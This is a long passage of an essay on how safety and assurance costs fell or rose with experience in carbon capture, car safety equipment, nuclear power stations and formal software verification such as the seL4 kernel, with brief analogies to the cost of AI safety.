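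### Was too little built for a fair test?

The 2007 forecast was conditional on the world building 100 GW of power stations with carbon capture, and it has built far less. *Carbon capture and storage in the UK* (Johnson, Broad and Brockway, 2025) puts operating capture capacity worldwide at 50.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A 1 GW coal plant that captured 90% of its emissions would capture roughly 6 million tonnes a year, so this is enough for about 8 GW. The capacity at power stations is even smaller, because the total includes capture from industry. By comparison, scrubbers took only 10 to 15 years to reach 50 GW.

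Whether we should already see a saving depends on how much earlier experience we count. In the forecast, capture units start with 10 GW of experience. Adding 8 GW to that is less than one doubling, which would cut the cost by about 9% at a learning rate of 11%. Differences between sites could easily hide a change that small. But if we start from a single plant that captures 1 million tonnes a year, growth to 50.9 million is 5.7 doublings, and the same learning rate would have cut the cost by almost half. A fall of that size should be visible in forty years of data. Rubin and colleagues warned that the right starting point is often ambiguous.

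The forecast for 100 GW therefore remains untested. IEAGHG's other studies from the same period tied their forecast to a date instead. They used contractors' expectations to predict that electricity from capture plants designed in 2020 would be 20% to 25% cheaper. Bacilieri and colleagues' finding is direct evidence against that prediction. Time and continued research were apparently not enough to lower the cost when few companies were building plants.

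Some supporters of carbon capture consider it unfair to demand lower costs before building more. A UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) paper argued that low unit costs can't be proven without building on a large scale, so it is circular to require proof first. That is a reasonable objection to using past costs as a reason to stop, but the same argument could be used to defend any technology that has not yet become cheaper. The paper also noted that one large pipeline and storage network might provide all the capacity an industrial region ever needs. Its size could lower the cost per tonne, but building only one would give engineers few chances to improve through repetition.

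Britain shows how engineers can go decades without gaining experience with a technology. The government ran two competitions to fund a demonstration plant, in 2007–11 and 2012–15, and abandoned both without choosing a winner, at a cost of £168 million. In December 2025 Britain still had no operating plant, although the government had promised £21.7 billion over 25 years. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, a summary of research published in *Nature Climate Change*, describes carbon capture as a technology that "barely exists". Johnson and colleagues cite failure rates of up to 82% among past projects worldwide, and engineers learn much less from a cancelled project than from a working plant. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that equipment added to existing plants will get cheaper with practice, because engineers have to adapt it to each site.

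Researchers still have to assume some future cost, and recent models do so in different ways. *Unlocking CCUS-Ready Coal Power Investments* (2026) assumes that both capture and compression will get cheaper, although the 2007 forecast assumed no learning in compression. *Decarbonizing Basic Chemicals Production in North America, Europe, Middle East, and China* (2025) assumes that learning is slow at first and speeds up as companies gain experience, which is closer to what happened with scrubbers. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues, 2026) models machines that take carbon dioxide from the open air. Its range of learning rates extends below zero, so costs could rise with experience. That range is easier to defend than assuming costs only fall, since carbon capture has no recorded fall in cost and scrubbers became more expensive before they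 became cheaper.

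## Car safety equipment, from airbags to lidar

Power companies gained almost nothing from scrubbers, but airbags and better brakes protect the person who pays for the car. Manufacturers can therefore sell some safety equipment before any law requires it. The cost records for car safety equipment are also unusually good. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began to evaluate the cost of its rules in 1975. Simons (2024) combines the results for the agency in *Cost and Weight Added by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS)*, which gives all prices in 2019 dollars.

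### Pricing a device by taking it apart

NHTSA's contractors buy the relevant parts of several popular models and take them apart. They weigh each piece, identify its material, and estimate the labour, machine time and tooling needed to make and assemble it. Where possible, they compare the same model before and after a rule took effect, and try to leave out changes made for styling. NHTSA then multiplies the manufacturing cost by 1.51 to cover the manufacturer's overheads and profit and the dealer's margin.

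Because NHTSA uses the same multiplier every year, a lower result means cheaper manufacturing and not thinner profits.

The method is much less informative about assurance, because the cost of crash-testing a design enters only through the multiplier. Taking a device apart therefore cannot show whether testing got cheaper. Simons also leaves out one-off redesign work that adds no equipment, and the changes manufacturers made to car frames to pass frontal crash tests.

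### Airbags, anti-lock brakes and stability control

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Electronic stability control uses the same hardware, plus extra sensors, to help prevent skids.

| Device | Model years examined | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's airbag | 1987 | $529 | 25.9 lb |
| | 1992–96 | $394 | 13.5 lb |
| | 2007 | $197 | 4.0 lb |
| Front passenger's airbag | 1992–96 | $156 | 13.3 lb |
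| | 2007 | $193 | 8.8 lb |
| Anti-lock brakes | 1989–90 | $849 | 35.3 lb |
| | 1992–94 | $754 | 23.5 lb |
| | 2004–06 | $473 | 10.7 lb |
| Stability control (extra cost) | 2004–06 | $143 | 1.8 lb |

The clearest saving is for anti-lock brakes, which became 44% cheaper in about 15 years and lost more than two-thirds of their weight. For stability control, Simons lists a cost of $268 in 1998 and $103 in 2019, but NHTSA priced the system only once. The other figures come from applying an assumed learning rate to that result, so they are not evidence that the cost fell.

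The combined cost of the driver's and passenger's airbags fell by 29%, from $550 in the mid-1990s to $389 in 2007. The driver's airbag alone became 63% cheaper between 1987 and 2007, but this overstates the saving. NHTSA assigns most of the cost of the shared electronics to the driver's side, and the passenger's side became more expensive as manufacturers added sensors.

Even that may overstate the fall in cost, because knee padding, a coil in the steering column and other wiring made up about $97 of the earlier total but have no separate entries in the 2007 list. Manufacturers had probably built the knee padding into the dashboard, where the contractors could no longer identify it. The cost of the airbags and their electronics alone fell from $453 to $389, or 14%. However, the later system could also detect a child in the passenger seat and hold back the airbag.

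### Learning rates for car equipment

NHTSA had early and late prices for five devices and calculated a learning rate for each: 13% for anti-lock brakes, 9% for adjustable head restraints, 7% for driver's airbags, 5% for dual brake cylinders and 4% for seat belts. Simons used an average of 7% for most other equipment. That average is lower than the 11% for scrubbers and much lower than the 20% for Wright's aeroplanes.

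The true average may be lower still. NHTSA also had two sets of prices for energy-absorbing steering columns, whose cost had risen slightly, but it left them out because the technology had changed so much. One type of rear seat belt also became more expensive. An average that includes only devices with roughly the same design over time will miss cases in which a redesign raised the cost.

A low learning rate can still produce a large saving if production grows enough. The sales and installation figures in the NHTSA report imply that manufacturers had fitted about 170,000 driver's airbags by the 1987 model year and about 240 million by 2007. That is more than ten doublings, so a 63% fall in cost is only about 9% per doubling.

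Costs fall more slowly once every new car has the device. Americans buy roughly 16 million cars and light trucks a year, so doubling cumulative production from 240 million airbags takes about 15 years. Simons calculates that, at the 7% rate, the driver's airbag became only $12 cheaper between 2007 and 2019.

Some rules, such as those on roof strength and fuel leaks in a crash, require engineers to design and test each car model individually rather than add a separate device. Simons assumes a learning rate of only 2% for these rules, reasoning that high production volumes offer little chance to learn. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it matters for AI because developers also have to test each new AI model.

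The largest saving in the NHTSA report came from reusing parts that cars already had. A 2005 rule requires all new vehicles from the 2008 model year onward to warn the driver when a tyre loses too much pressure. Most manufacturers put a battery-powered sensor in each wheel, at an average cost of $205 per car. Others wrote software that detects a soft tyre from the wheel-speed sensors in the anti-lock brakes, which costs about $10. Early versions of the software did not meet the rule because they could not detect when all four tyres were losing pressure together, but Audi introduced a version that met it in 2009. The software method reached 29% of new cars in 2017, then fell to 10% in 2019 after Toyota went back to sensors in the wheels.

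### The airbag forecast

Carmakers resisted an airbag requirement for years, citing cost, the risk of liability claims, doubts about reliability, and cheaper alternatives. When the Department of Transportation issued its rule in 1984, it expected airbags for both front seats to cost about $320 per car in high-volume production, or a little over $700 in 2019 dollars. NHTSA's contractors later priced the pair, also in 2019 dollars, at $550 in the mid-1990s and $389 in 2007. The forecast was more than a quarter above the actual cost after about ten years and nearly twice the actual cost after 23.

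Airbags nevertheless turned out to be worse value than the government had expected. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham, 2002) found this by comparing the 1984 assumptions with crash data and equipment costs from 1997. Since the equipment had cost less than forecast, the government had probably overestimated the benefits.

Some early airbags also injured or killed people, especially children. By the 1996 model year, manufacturers had sold more than 20 million cars with passenger airbags. In 1997 NHTSA relaxed its crash test so that manufacturers could fit airbags that inflated less forcefully, and most did this by removing some of the propellant. The agency also let them fit an off switch, at about $39, in vehicles with no room for a child seat in the back. A later rule, phased in from 2003, required airbags that reduced the risk to children. In the 2007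 systems, sensors and electronics made up $60 of the passenger-side system's $193 cost. Manufacturers were therefore still paying to make airbags safe about 20 years after introducing them.

### The total cost per car

Individual devices became cheaper, but the total cost of safety equipment rose almost sevenfold. The table shows Simons's total for an average new car as a share of the average price buyers paid.

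| Year | Safety equipment per car | Average price of a new car | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $352 | – | – |
| 1970 | $449 | $18,360 | 2.4% |
| 1980 | $570 | $20,130 | 2.8% |
| 1990 | $912 | $26,547 | 3.4% |
| 2000 | $1,632 | $30,284 | 5.4% |
| 2010 | $2,270 | $29,104 | 7.8% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | $26,385 | 9.2% |

These totals exclude equipment that every vehicle already had in 1965, such as basic brakes and headlights. They also exclude newer features that NHTSA had not proposed to require by January 2021, including automatic emergency braking.

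The total cost per car fell by 9% between 1976 and 1985, when NHTSA introduced no major new rules, partly because of learning and partly because cars became smaller. It then rose as manufacturers added equipment. Side airbags, tyre-pressure warnings, rear cameras and stability control, which few or no cars had in 1997, together cost $655 per car in 2019 and account for 80% of the rise in the total between those years. NHTSA estimates that the cost of the two front airbags fell by about 31% over the same period.

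The average cost per car can also rise while a device gets cheaper, if more cars have it. Anti-lock brakes added $294 to the average car in 2004 and $433 in 2012. The price of each system fell during those years, but the share of new cars with one rose to 100%.

Rules account for only part of the total. NHTSA never issued a separate requirement for anti-lock brakes in cars, and many manufacturers fitted them voluntarily. In its analysis of the stability-control rule, NHTSA (2007) put the combined cost of stability control and anti-lock brakes at $479 per vehicle in 2005 dollars. It estimated that the rule would add an average of only $58 per vehicle, because manufacturers already planned to fit the equipment to most vehicles by 2011.

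Simons attributes 66% of the 2019 total for cars to rules. This is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that voluntary use would have stopped growing as soon as NHTSA proposed each rule. In the 2007 model year, half of new light trucks already had stability control, up from 17% two years earlier. Manufacturers would very likely have kept adding it without a rule.

The increased spending on safety equipment brought a large benefit. Kahane's *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards* estimated that a core group of safety technologies added $11.4 billion to the cost of new vehicles in 2002 and saved 20,851 lives that year, at about $544,000 per life in 2002 dollars. The calculation compares the cost of equipping one year's new vehicles with the lives saved in vehicles of every age, so it is only a rough guide to what the newest equipment achieved. A later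 NHTSA presentation put the annual cost of safety technology at $26 billion and the value of the lives saved at $260 billion.

Safety equipment made up almost four times as large a share of a car's price in 2019 as in 1970, but the 2019 car does much more to protect people. The alignment tax could rise in the same way if AI developers keep adding safeguards.

### Lidar and the cost of showing that a driverless car is safe

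Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and many self-driving cars use it to map their surroundings. Its price has fallen much faster than that of airbags or brakes. In 2017 John Krafcik, then chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said a top-end sensor had cost about $75,000 in 2009 and that Waymo had cut the cost by 90% by designing its own. In November 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai told Reuters its next sensor for ordinary cars would sell for less than $200.

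Those prices are for different products. The early sensor spun on the roof to scan in every direction and contained 64 separate lasers, while Hesai's faces forward and combines many of the components on chips. Hesai's annual results show that its revenue per sensor fell by 72% between 2022 and 2024, from roughly 14,900 yuan to 4,100, as annual shipments rose from about 80,000 sensors to 502,000. Part of that fall came from a shift in sales towards cheaper models for ordinary cars, so it does not give a reliable learning rate.

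Cheaper sensors do not reduce the cost of showing that the whole car is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Those drivers average roughly 90 million miles per death, so the required distance is about three times the average interval between failures, as with the Minuteman's parts. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover it.

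Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is strong evidence about Waymo's overall record, but weaker evidence about rare situations or new software that has not covered many miles.

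In a rare situation that same month, several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

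By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026). As Waymo grows, it can spread the cost of finding and correcting such faults over more rides, but it needs fresh evidence for each new type of road or major software change.

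## Nuclear power stations

Nuclear power is the main example of a technology whose cost rose as the industry gained experience, a pattern researchers call negative learning. Safety requirements affect nearly every part of a nuclear plant, from the thickness of its walls to the builders' records. Researchers therefore have to start with the increase in the whole plant's cost and work out how much of it came from safety, whereas NHTSA's contractors could price airbags by taking them apart.

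Most studies compare overnight costs per kilowatt of capacity. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if its owner could build it overnight and pay no interest. A large reactor has a capacity of about a million kilowatts, so $1,000 per kilowatt is about $1 billion per reactor.

### The American and French records

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers the overnight costs of 107 American plants. The cost of a new plant rose by 115% with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, which is a learning rate of −115%. Three doublings at that rate multiply the cost by about ten. Under international guidelines, planners should expect costs to fall by 6% per doubling once the industry has built 8 GW of a design.

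An average for the whole industry could hide savings from repeating a design, because companies were also introducing new ones. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore looked separately at the four standard reactor designs whose plants each totaled more than 8 GW. Costs rose for all four, and for three the first plant was the cheapest. However, plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways, so none of the four was a true case of building the same plant repeatedly.

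France had much better conditions for learning. A single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in batches and managed their construction itself, under stable safety rules. It built 58 reactors, which supplied close to 80% of the country's electricity. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) shows that costs rose there too. Grubler's longer report, *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (2009), also shows that each new type of reactor took longer to build.

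| Type of reactor | Number built | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|
| 900 megawatts, American design | 34 | 63–67 months |
| 1,300 megawatts, American design | 8 | 78 months |
| 1,300 megawatts, with more French components | 12 | 90 months |
| 1,500 megawatts, new French design | 4 | 126 months |

Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he estimated them from the programme's total spending in each year and the dates of construction. His best estimate is that the cost per kilowatt rose from 4,200 francs (about $710) in 1974 to 14,500 francs (about $2,450) for the last four reactors, all in 1998 money. Other assumptions give an increase of between 3-fold and 4.2-fold. Total capacity doubled about three and a half times between the completion of the first six reactors and the end of the programme, so the cost per kilowatt rose by very roughly 40% per doubling.

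For years EDF allowed no design changes within a batch. Marcel Boiteux, the head of EDF, recalled telling engineers with good ideas that "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing." Grubler blames the rising cost mainly on the changes between batches. EDF wanted larger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted a French design. The last reactor type had a faulty pipe layout that led to a leak in 1998, and its digital control system had serious problems. EDF had also overestimated electricity demand. After 1981 it spread its few remaining orders over more years to preserve jobs and skills, which probably made each reactor slower and more expensive to build.

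The new designs were safer, but Grubler thinks safety explains little of the cost increase because it was never the main reason for the changes. He did not estimate the cost of the safety features separately, so this is his judgement.

The increase may also have been smaller than he estimated. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used construction costs that France's national auditors published in 2012, and found a smaller rise and evidence that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. Either way, sustained research did not make French reactors cheaper. France had spent about $20 billion (in 2008 dollars) on civilian nuclear research before the main building programme began.

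### The argument over the worldwide data

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that earlier researchers had generalised from two countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built, and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power. In the Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus made the stronger claim that costs come down and stabilise if a country builds several plants of one design under sensible rules.

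Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, gives some of their figures by country, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979 |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 for most begun in the 1970s | $2,200–5,700 for those begun from the 1980s to 2004 |
| South Korea | $3,527 for the first, begun in 1972 | $1,690 for two begun in 1997, then $1,762–2,061 for four begun in 2008–13 |

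Two groups of researchers published criticisms. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected mainly that the cost figures left out interest. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Including interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion in the first period and $2.9 billion in the second. Overnight costs exclude that increase, much of which came from slower construction.

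Koomey and colleagues also argued that the early falls in cost came from small demonstration reactors that had little in common with modern ones, and that only South Korea's costs had fallen since. They considered the French auditors' figures too low, because the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque relied on the same figures when they estimated a smaller increase in French costs.

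In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues questioned the South Korean data, which came from the country's nuclear utility and which nobody had audited. Lovering and colleagues gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 26 and 28 in different places, so the utility had probably supplied estimates for some unfinished ones. Gilbert and colleagues also cited a separate study of 180 reactors, which found that over 97% had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for other thermal power stations and 1% for solar plants.

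Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that the critics had confused whether reactors get more expensive over time with whether each one exceeds its budget. That is a fair point about the overruns, since an industry could exceed every budget while its costs fell, but it does not answer the objection about interest. The critics are right that the data contain little evidence of falling costs outside South Korea. Still, costs rose far more in the United States than in France or Japan, and that difference needs an explanation.

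### Where the extra money went

To find the cause of the American cost increase, Eash-Gates and colleagues used a government database of costs for a typical plant with one common reactor design. They divided the plant's cost into 61 items, such as the turbine or the fuel storage building, and compared each item's cost in 1976 and 1987. They calculated an item's share of the increase by dividing its cost increase by the increase for the whole plant.

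Indirect costs caused 72% of the rise. These are the costs of work and facilities that support construction but do not become part of the plant, such as engineering design, purchasing, scheduling, on-site supervision and temporary buildings. A learning curve for reactor hardware would leave out most of this increase.

The database's compilers gave many reasons for it in 1988. Safety rules and technical standards had multiplied, and designs kept changing in response. Engineers had not finished their drawings far enough ahead of construction. Workers had to redo finished work, managers were preoccupied with inspections, and morale was low. Some of these are effects of regulation, others are failures of management, and several are both.

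Construction workers also got less done per hour. Between 1976 and 1987, the volume of steel a worker installed per hour fell by 40%, and the volume of concrete by 50%. At constant wages, that raises the labour cost per cubic metre by two-thirds for steel and doubles it for concrete. Productivity in American construction as a whole also fell, but only by about 14% over the period studied. According to interviews, skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, work areas were overcrowded, or crews' schedules clashed.

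Productivity was even worse at the two American projects of the 2010s, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina. Crews there installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

### The containment building

The containment building is the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident and protects the reactor from impacts such as an aircraft crash. It exists almost entirely for safety, and its shape is simple enough to model from published drawings. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated the direct cost of each part as

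cost per watt = (V/Q) × (f·p + w/v)

Here V is the volume of the structure and Q is the plant's electrical output. The first term in the second bracket is the cost of materials, where f is the fraction of the volume that a material takes up and p is its price. The second term is the cost of labour, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume a worker installs per hour.

These variables multiply one another, so the calculation then uses logarithms to divide the increase among them. For example, if wages doubled and productivity halved, labour would cost four times as much, and the calculation would attribute half of the increase to each change.

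The building's design stayed the same from 1976 to 1987, but its cost rose, mainly because the same walls took more hours of work to build.

From 1987 to 2017, costs rose mainly because of a new design, the Westinghouse AP1000. Older plants need pumps and operators to cool the reactor in an emergency. The AP1000 relies partly on air that circulates naturally between a steel shell and an outer concrete wall. To make room for the air, engineers had to separate the shell from the wall. The two had previously supported each other, and now each had to be strong enough to stand alone. The steel shell became five times as thick, which was the largest single cause of the increase and accounted for 70% of it. The new steel was cheaper and faster to install, but the shell needed so much more of it that the cost still rose. To cancel out the increase, crews would have had to install steel and reinforcing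 bars ten times as fast.

Over the whole period, the cost of the building more than doubled, with about 80% of the increase coming after 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that roughly 30% of the increase came from research and development, which includes the new design, and another 30% from safety staff and inspections that slowed work on the site. They attributed most of the rest to worsening performance that no rule had directly required, such as late deliveries of materials.

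The second 30% covers only direct interference with the work, so it isn't the full cost of safety regulation. The new cooling system was also partly a safety improvement, and if all the research and development counted as safety, the share would be about 60%. The division between causes also depends on how the researchers interpreted patents, articles and worker surveys. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant.

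### Changing rules or poor construction?

People who blame regulation point to requirements that changed while plants were under construction. Pielke cites a count of federal guides to acceptable design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. A 1971 court decision led to new rules that affected 88 reactors being planned or built. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more rules followed. Plants under construction at the time had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to finish.

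A late change is expensive even if the new equipment is cheap. The owner pays for the original work, its removal and the replacement, while other crews wait. Delay also adds interest, about $8 million a month if the owner has borrowed $1 billion at 10% a year.

The other side blames the rising costs on one-off designs, poor management and lost skills. In a Greentech Media article, *The problem with comparing learning rates across energy technologies*, Lovering and colleagues describe dozens of American utilities hiring dozens of construction firms to build ever-changing designs. They call it nonsensical to expect learning in those conditions. Costs also began to rise before most of the rules existed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, they rose by 15% to 20% in the year to March 1968. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before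 Three Mile Island, although the number of rules was already growing by then.

The two new reactors at Vogtle cost about $35 billion, against a first estimate of $14 billion. According to a Department of Energy report that Pielke summarises, the overruns came from an unfinished design at the start of construction, late and incomplete deliveries, an inexperienced workforce after a 30-year gap, and components that failed their tests 40% to 80% of the time and needed rework. Rules from the 1970s can't be blamed for these problems. The tests are an assurance cost, but the builders were responsible for the failures.

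Comparing plants that faced the same rules at the same time could help separate the effect of regulation from the effects of management and design. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* mentions St. Lucie-2 in Florida, which was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident but took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Other plants of that generation cost more than three times as much. Rules alone can't explain the gap, so management or design must have mattered a lot, though one well-run project doesn't show how large the effect was on average.

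A record of every piece of rework and the reason for it would be better still. The nearest thing is a breakdown of spending on retrofits. Touran (2020), a nuclear engineer, says retrofits added about 28% to the capital cost of American plants. Rules that followed Three Mile Island accounted for 12% of the retrofit spending, other rules for 50%, and changes that utilities chose to make to improve operations for the remaining 38%. Regulation was therefore the main reason for retrofits, but retrofits added too little to explain a tenfold increase in cost.

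Researchers could also compare the same reactor under different regulators. China has built its own reactor design in Pakistan at about twice the Chinese cost, according to a talk by the energy researcher Shangwei Liu, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. The reactor design can't explain the difference, but Pakistan's suppliers and workers could, as well as its regulator.

On this evidence, both sides are partly right, and the two causes made each other worse. A new rule does more damage when the builder has not finished the design, and a utility with a one-off plant has to work out how to comply on its own.

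### What the extra safety was worth

NHTSA could divide the cost of car safety equipment by the number of lives it saved. Nuclear accidents are too rare for that calculation, and none of these cost studies measured how much the new requirements reduced risk. A rough estimate can still show what the requirements might have been worth.

Gilbert and colleagues cite an analysis of 216 nuclear accidents and incidents, which put the cost of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at $259 billion and that of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at $166 billion. The analysis estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That is an expected loss of $2 million to $5 million per reactor each year across the world's 400 or so reactors, or about $80 million to $190 million per reactor over 40 years.

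This is the risk that remained after decades of improvement. If the standards of the early 1970s would have left it ten times as high, the improvements would have been worth about $700 million to $1.7 billion per reactor. That could justify an extra $700 to $1,700 per kilowatt, but not the almost $10,000 increase at the most expensive American plants. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores smaller accidents and the chance of one much worse than Fukushima.

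Owners would probably not have paid for all of these safety measures voluntarily. Governments generally require a plant to carry insurance for only a fraction of what a severe accident would cost, so the public would pay the rest.

### South Korea and China

South Korea imported its first reactors, then settled on a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. According to Lovering and colleagues, the overnight cost fell by about half over 25 years and then rose slightly. Going from one reactor to 28 is 4.8 doublings, so the learning rate for the whole period was about 11% to 13%, close to that for scrubbers. This is the best nuclear result on record, but it comes from the utility's own unaudited data. In 2012 a scandal over the certification of parts delayed several plants, so some of the earlier saving may have come from inadequate assurance.

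Nuclear costs in China halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, according to *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a comment article in *Nature*. The article estimates that costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. Chinese reactors usually take five to six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones.

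Liu said in his talk that he took each plant's total cost from news reports, statistical yearbooks and environmental filings, then subtracted interest, assuming a rate of 3.5%. As in South Korea, there were no independent audits. He put the current cost at $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt. Pielke, citing the *Nature* article, gives only $1,300 for the newest Chinese design, so the exact cost is uncertain.

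Costs fell mainly because Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones. Plants with a larger share of Chinese parts and services cost less, and some Chinese components, such as pumps and cranes, were half the price of imports. Experience reduced costs much less. For one of the two main Chinese designs, Liu found no statistically significant fall in cost as builders gained experience. The other design got cheaper, but its builders were also switching to local suppliers and putting more reactors on each site. Construction firms got faster at putting up the buildings as they gained experience, while the firms that installed equipment got slower, probably because the equipment kept changing and became more complicated.

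Stricter safety requirements raised costs in China too. After Fukushima the government turned to reactors with more advanced safety features, and the first of each type was slower and more expensive to build. One plant with a new French design cost 70% more than planned.

Stable regulation can't explain the national differences by itself, because France had it and costs still rose, though it probably kept them from rising as steeply as in the United States. The evidence that standard designs help control costs is stronger. French costs stayed fairly level within each series of reactors and jumped from one series to the next, and South Korea's fell while it repeated one design. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a study in which standardisation lowered costs in both France and the United States. But a standard reactor was not enough in the United States, where the rest of the plant and the rules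 kept changing.

Building reactors steadily matters partly because suppliers will not invest in factories without reliable orders. It also preserves skills, as the trouble at Vogtle after a 30-year gap in construction suggests. The second new reactor there cost less than the first, so some learning is possible even in the United States.

These conditions tend to occur together. China and South Korea had stable policies, repeated designs and regular orders, and state-owned companies ran both programmes. Nye adds in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* that Chinese developers can borrow cheaply, which lowers the total cost but not the overnight cost. With so few countries to compare, we cannot say how much each condition contributed. China's largest saving, from replacing expensive imports, is also hard to repeat because a country can make that switch only once.

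## Mathematical proof that software is correct

In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. Nearly all the overhead is assurance cost, whereas the builders of a reactor pay for steel and concrete as well as inspections. For decades only a few projects could afford formal verification, but since about 2025 AI models have made it much cheaper.

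### What a proof covers

Suppose a function returns the item at position i in a list of n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1. A careless version might read whatever lies in memory beyond the end of the list, which can crash the program or leak a password. The specification requires that, for every list and every i, the function never reads outside positions 0 to n − 1. A careful version first checks whether 0 ≤ i < n. If so, it returns item i. Otherwise, it returns an error.

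The proof has two cases. If the check succeeds, i lies between 0 and n − 1, so the function reads inside the list. If the check fails, the function reads nothing. These two cases cover every possible i. Testing them all would take almost 600 years at a billion per second, because i can have 2^64 values on a modern computer. If the programmer had typed i ≤ n by mistake, the proof would fail, because i = n passes the check but lies outside the list.

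However, a proof guarantees only what the specification states. A function that always returns an error also satisfies this specification, because it never reads anything.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In July 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that a small kernel called seL4 always follows its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) believed it was the first such proof for a general-purpose kernel.

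The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covers 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it. The proof is 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, so the proof took roughly 90% of the total effort. Nine of those 20 person-years went into general tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team therefore expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only 6 person-years.

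The proof revealed 144 defects in the C code that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already revealed 16.

A follow-up paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014), puts the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code, or $127 for a repeat of the project. It compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. That level requires less evidence than the seL4 proof provides. The comparison is rough and comes from the team that wrote the proof, but it suggests that verification was already competitive on cost for the minority of software buyers who needed very high assurance.

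Verification had also stopped making software much slower. In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, had to simplify its kernel so much for the proof that the kernel ran about ten times slower. The verified seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message, its most important operation, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version.

### The cost of re-proving after a change

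A proof applies to one version of the code. The seL4 team recorded how much person-time it took to update the proof after different changes.

| Change | Time to write the code | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New command combining existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts and memory management | Several months | 18–24 months |
| One-use permission to answer a message | – | About 12 months |

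The last change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much work as the original proof. The proof depends on more than 150 rules that must hold at all times, such as that a reference always points to an object of the right type. The new permission broke several of these rules, and the team had to prove the replacements for every operation in the kernel. A company that changes its software every week would have to do this kind of work constantly.

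But the existing proof reduced the effort needed for some later work. Proving that a program cannot alter data without authorisation took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could reason about the short specification instead of the C code. The team estimated the same proof would otherwise have taken about ten times as long.

### Proofs written by AI

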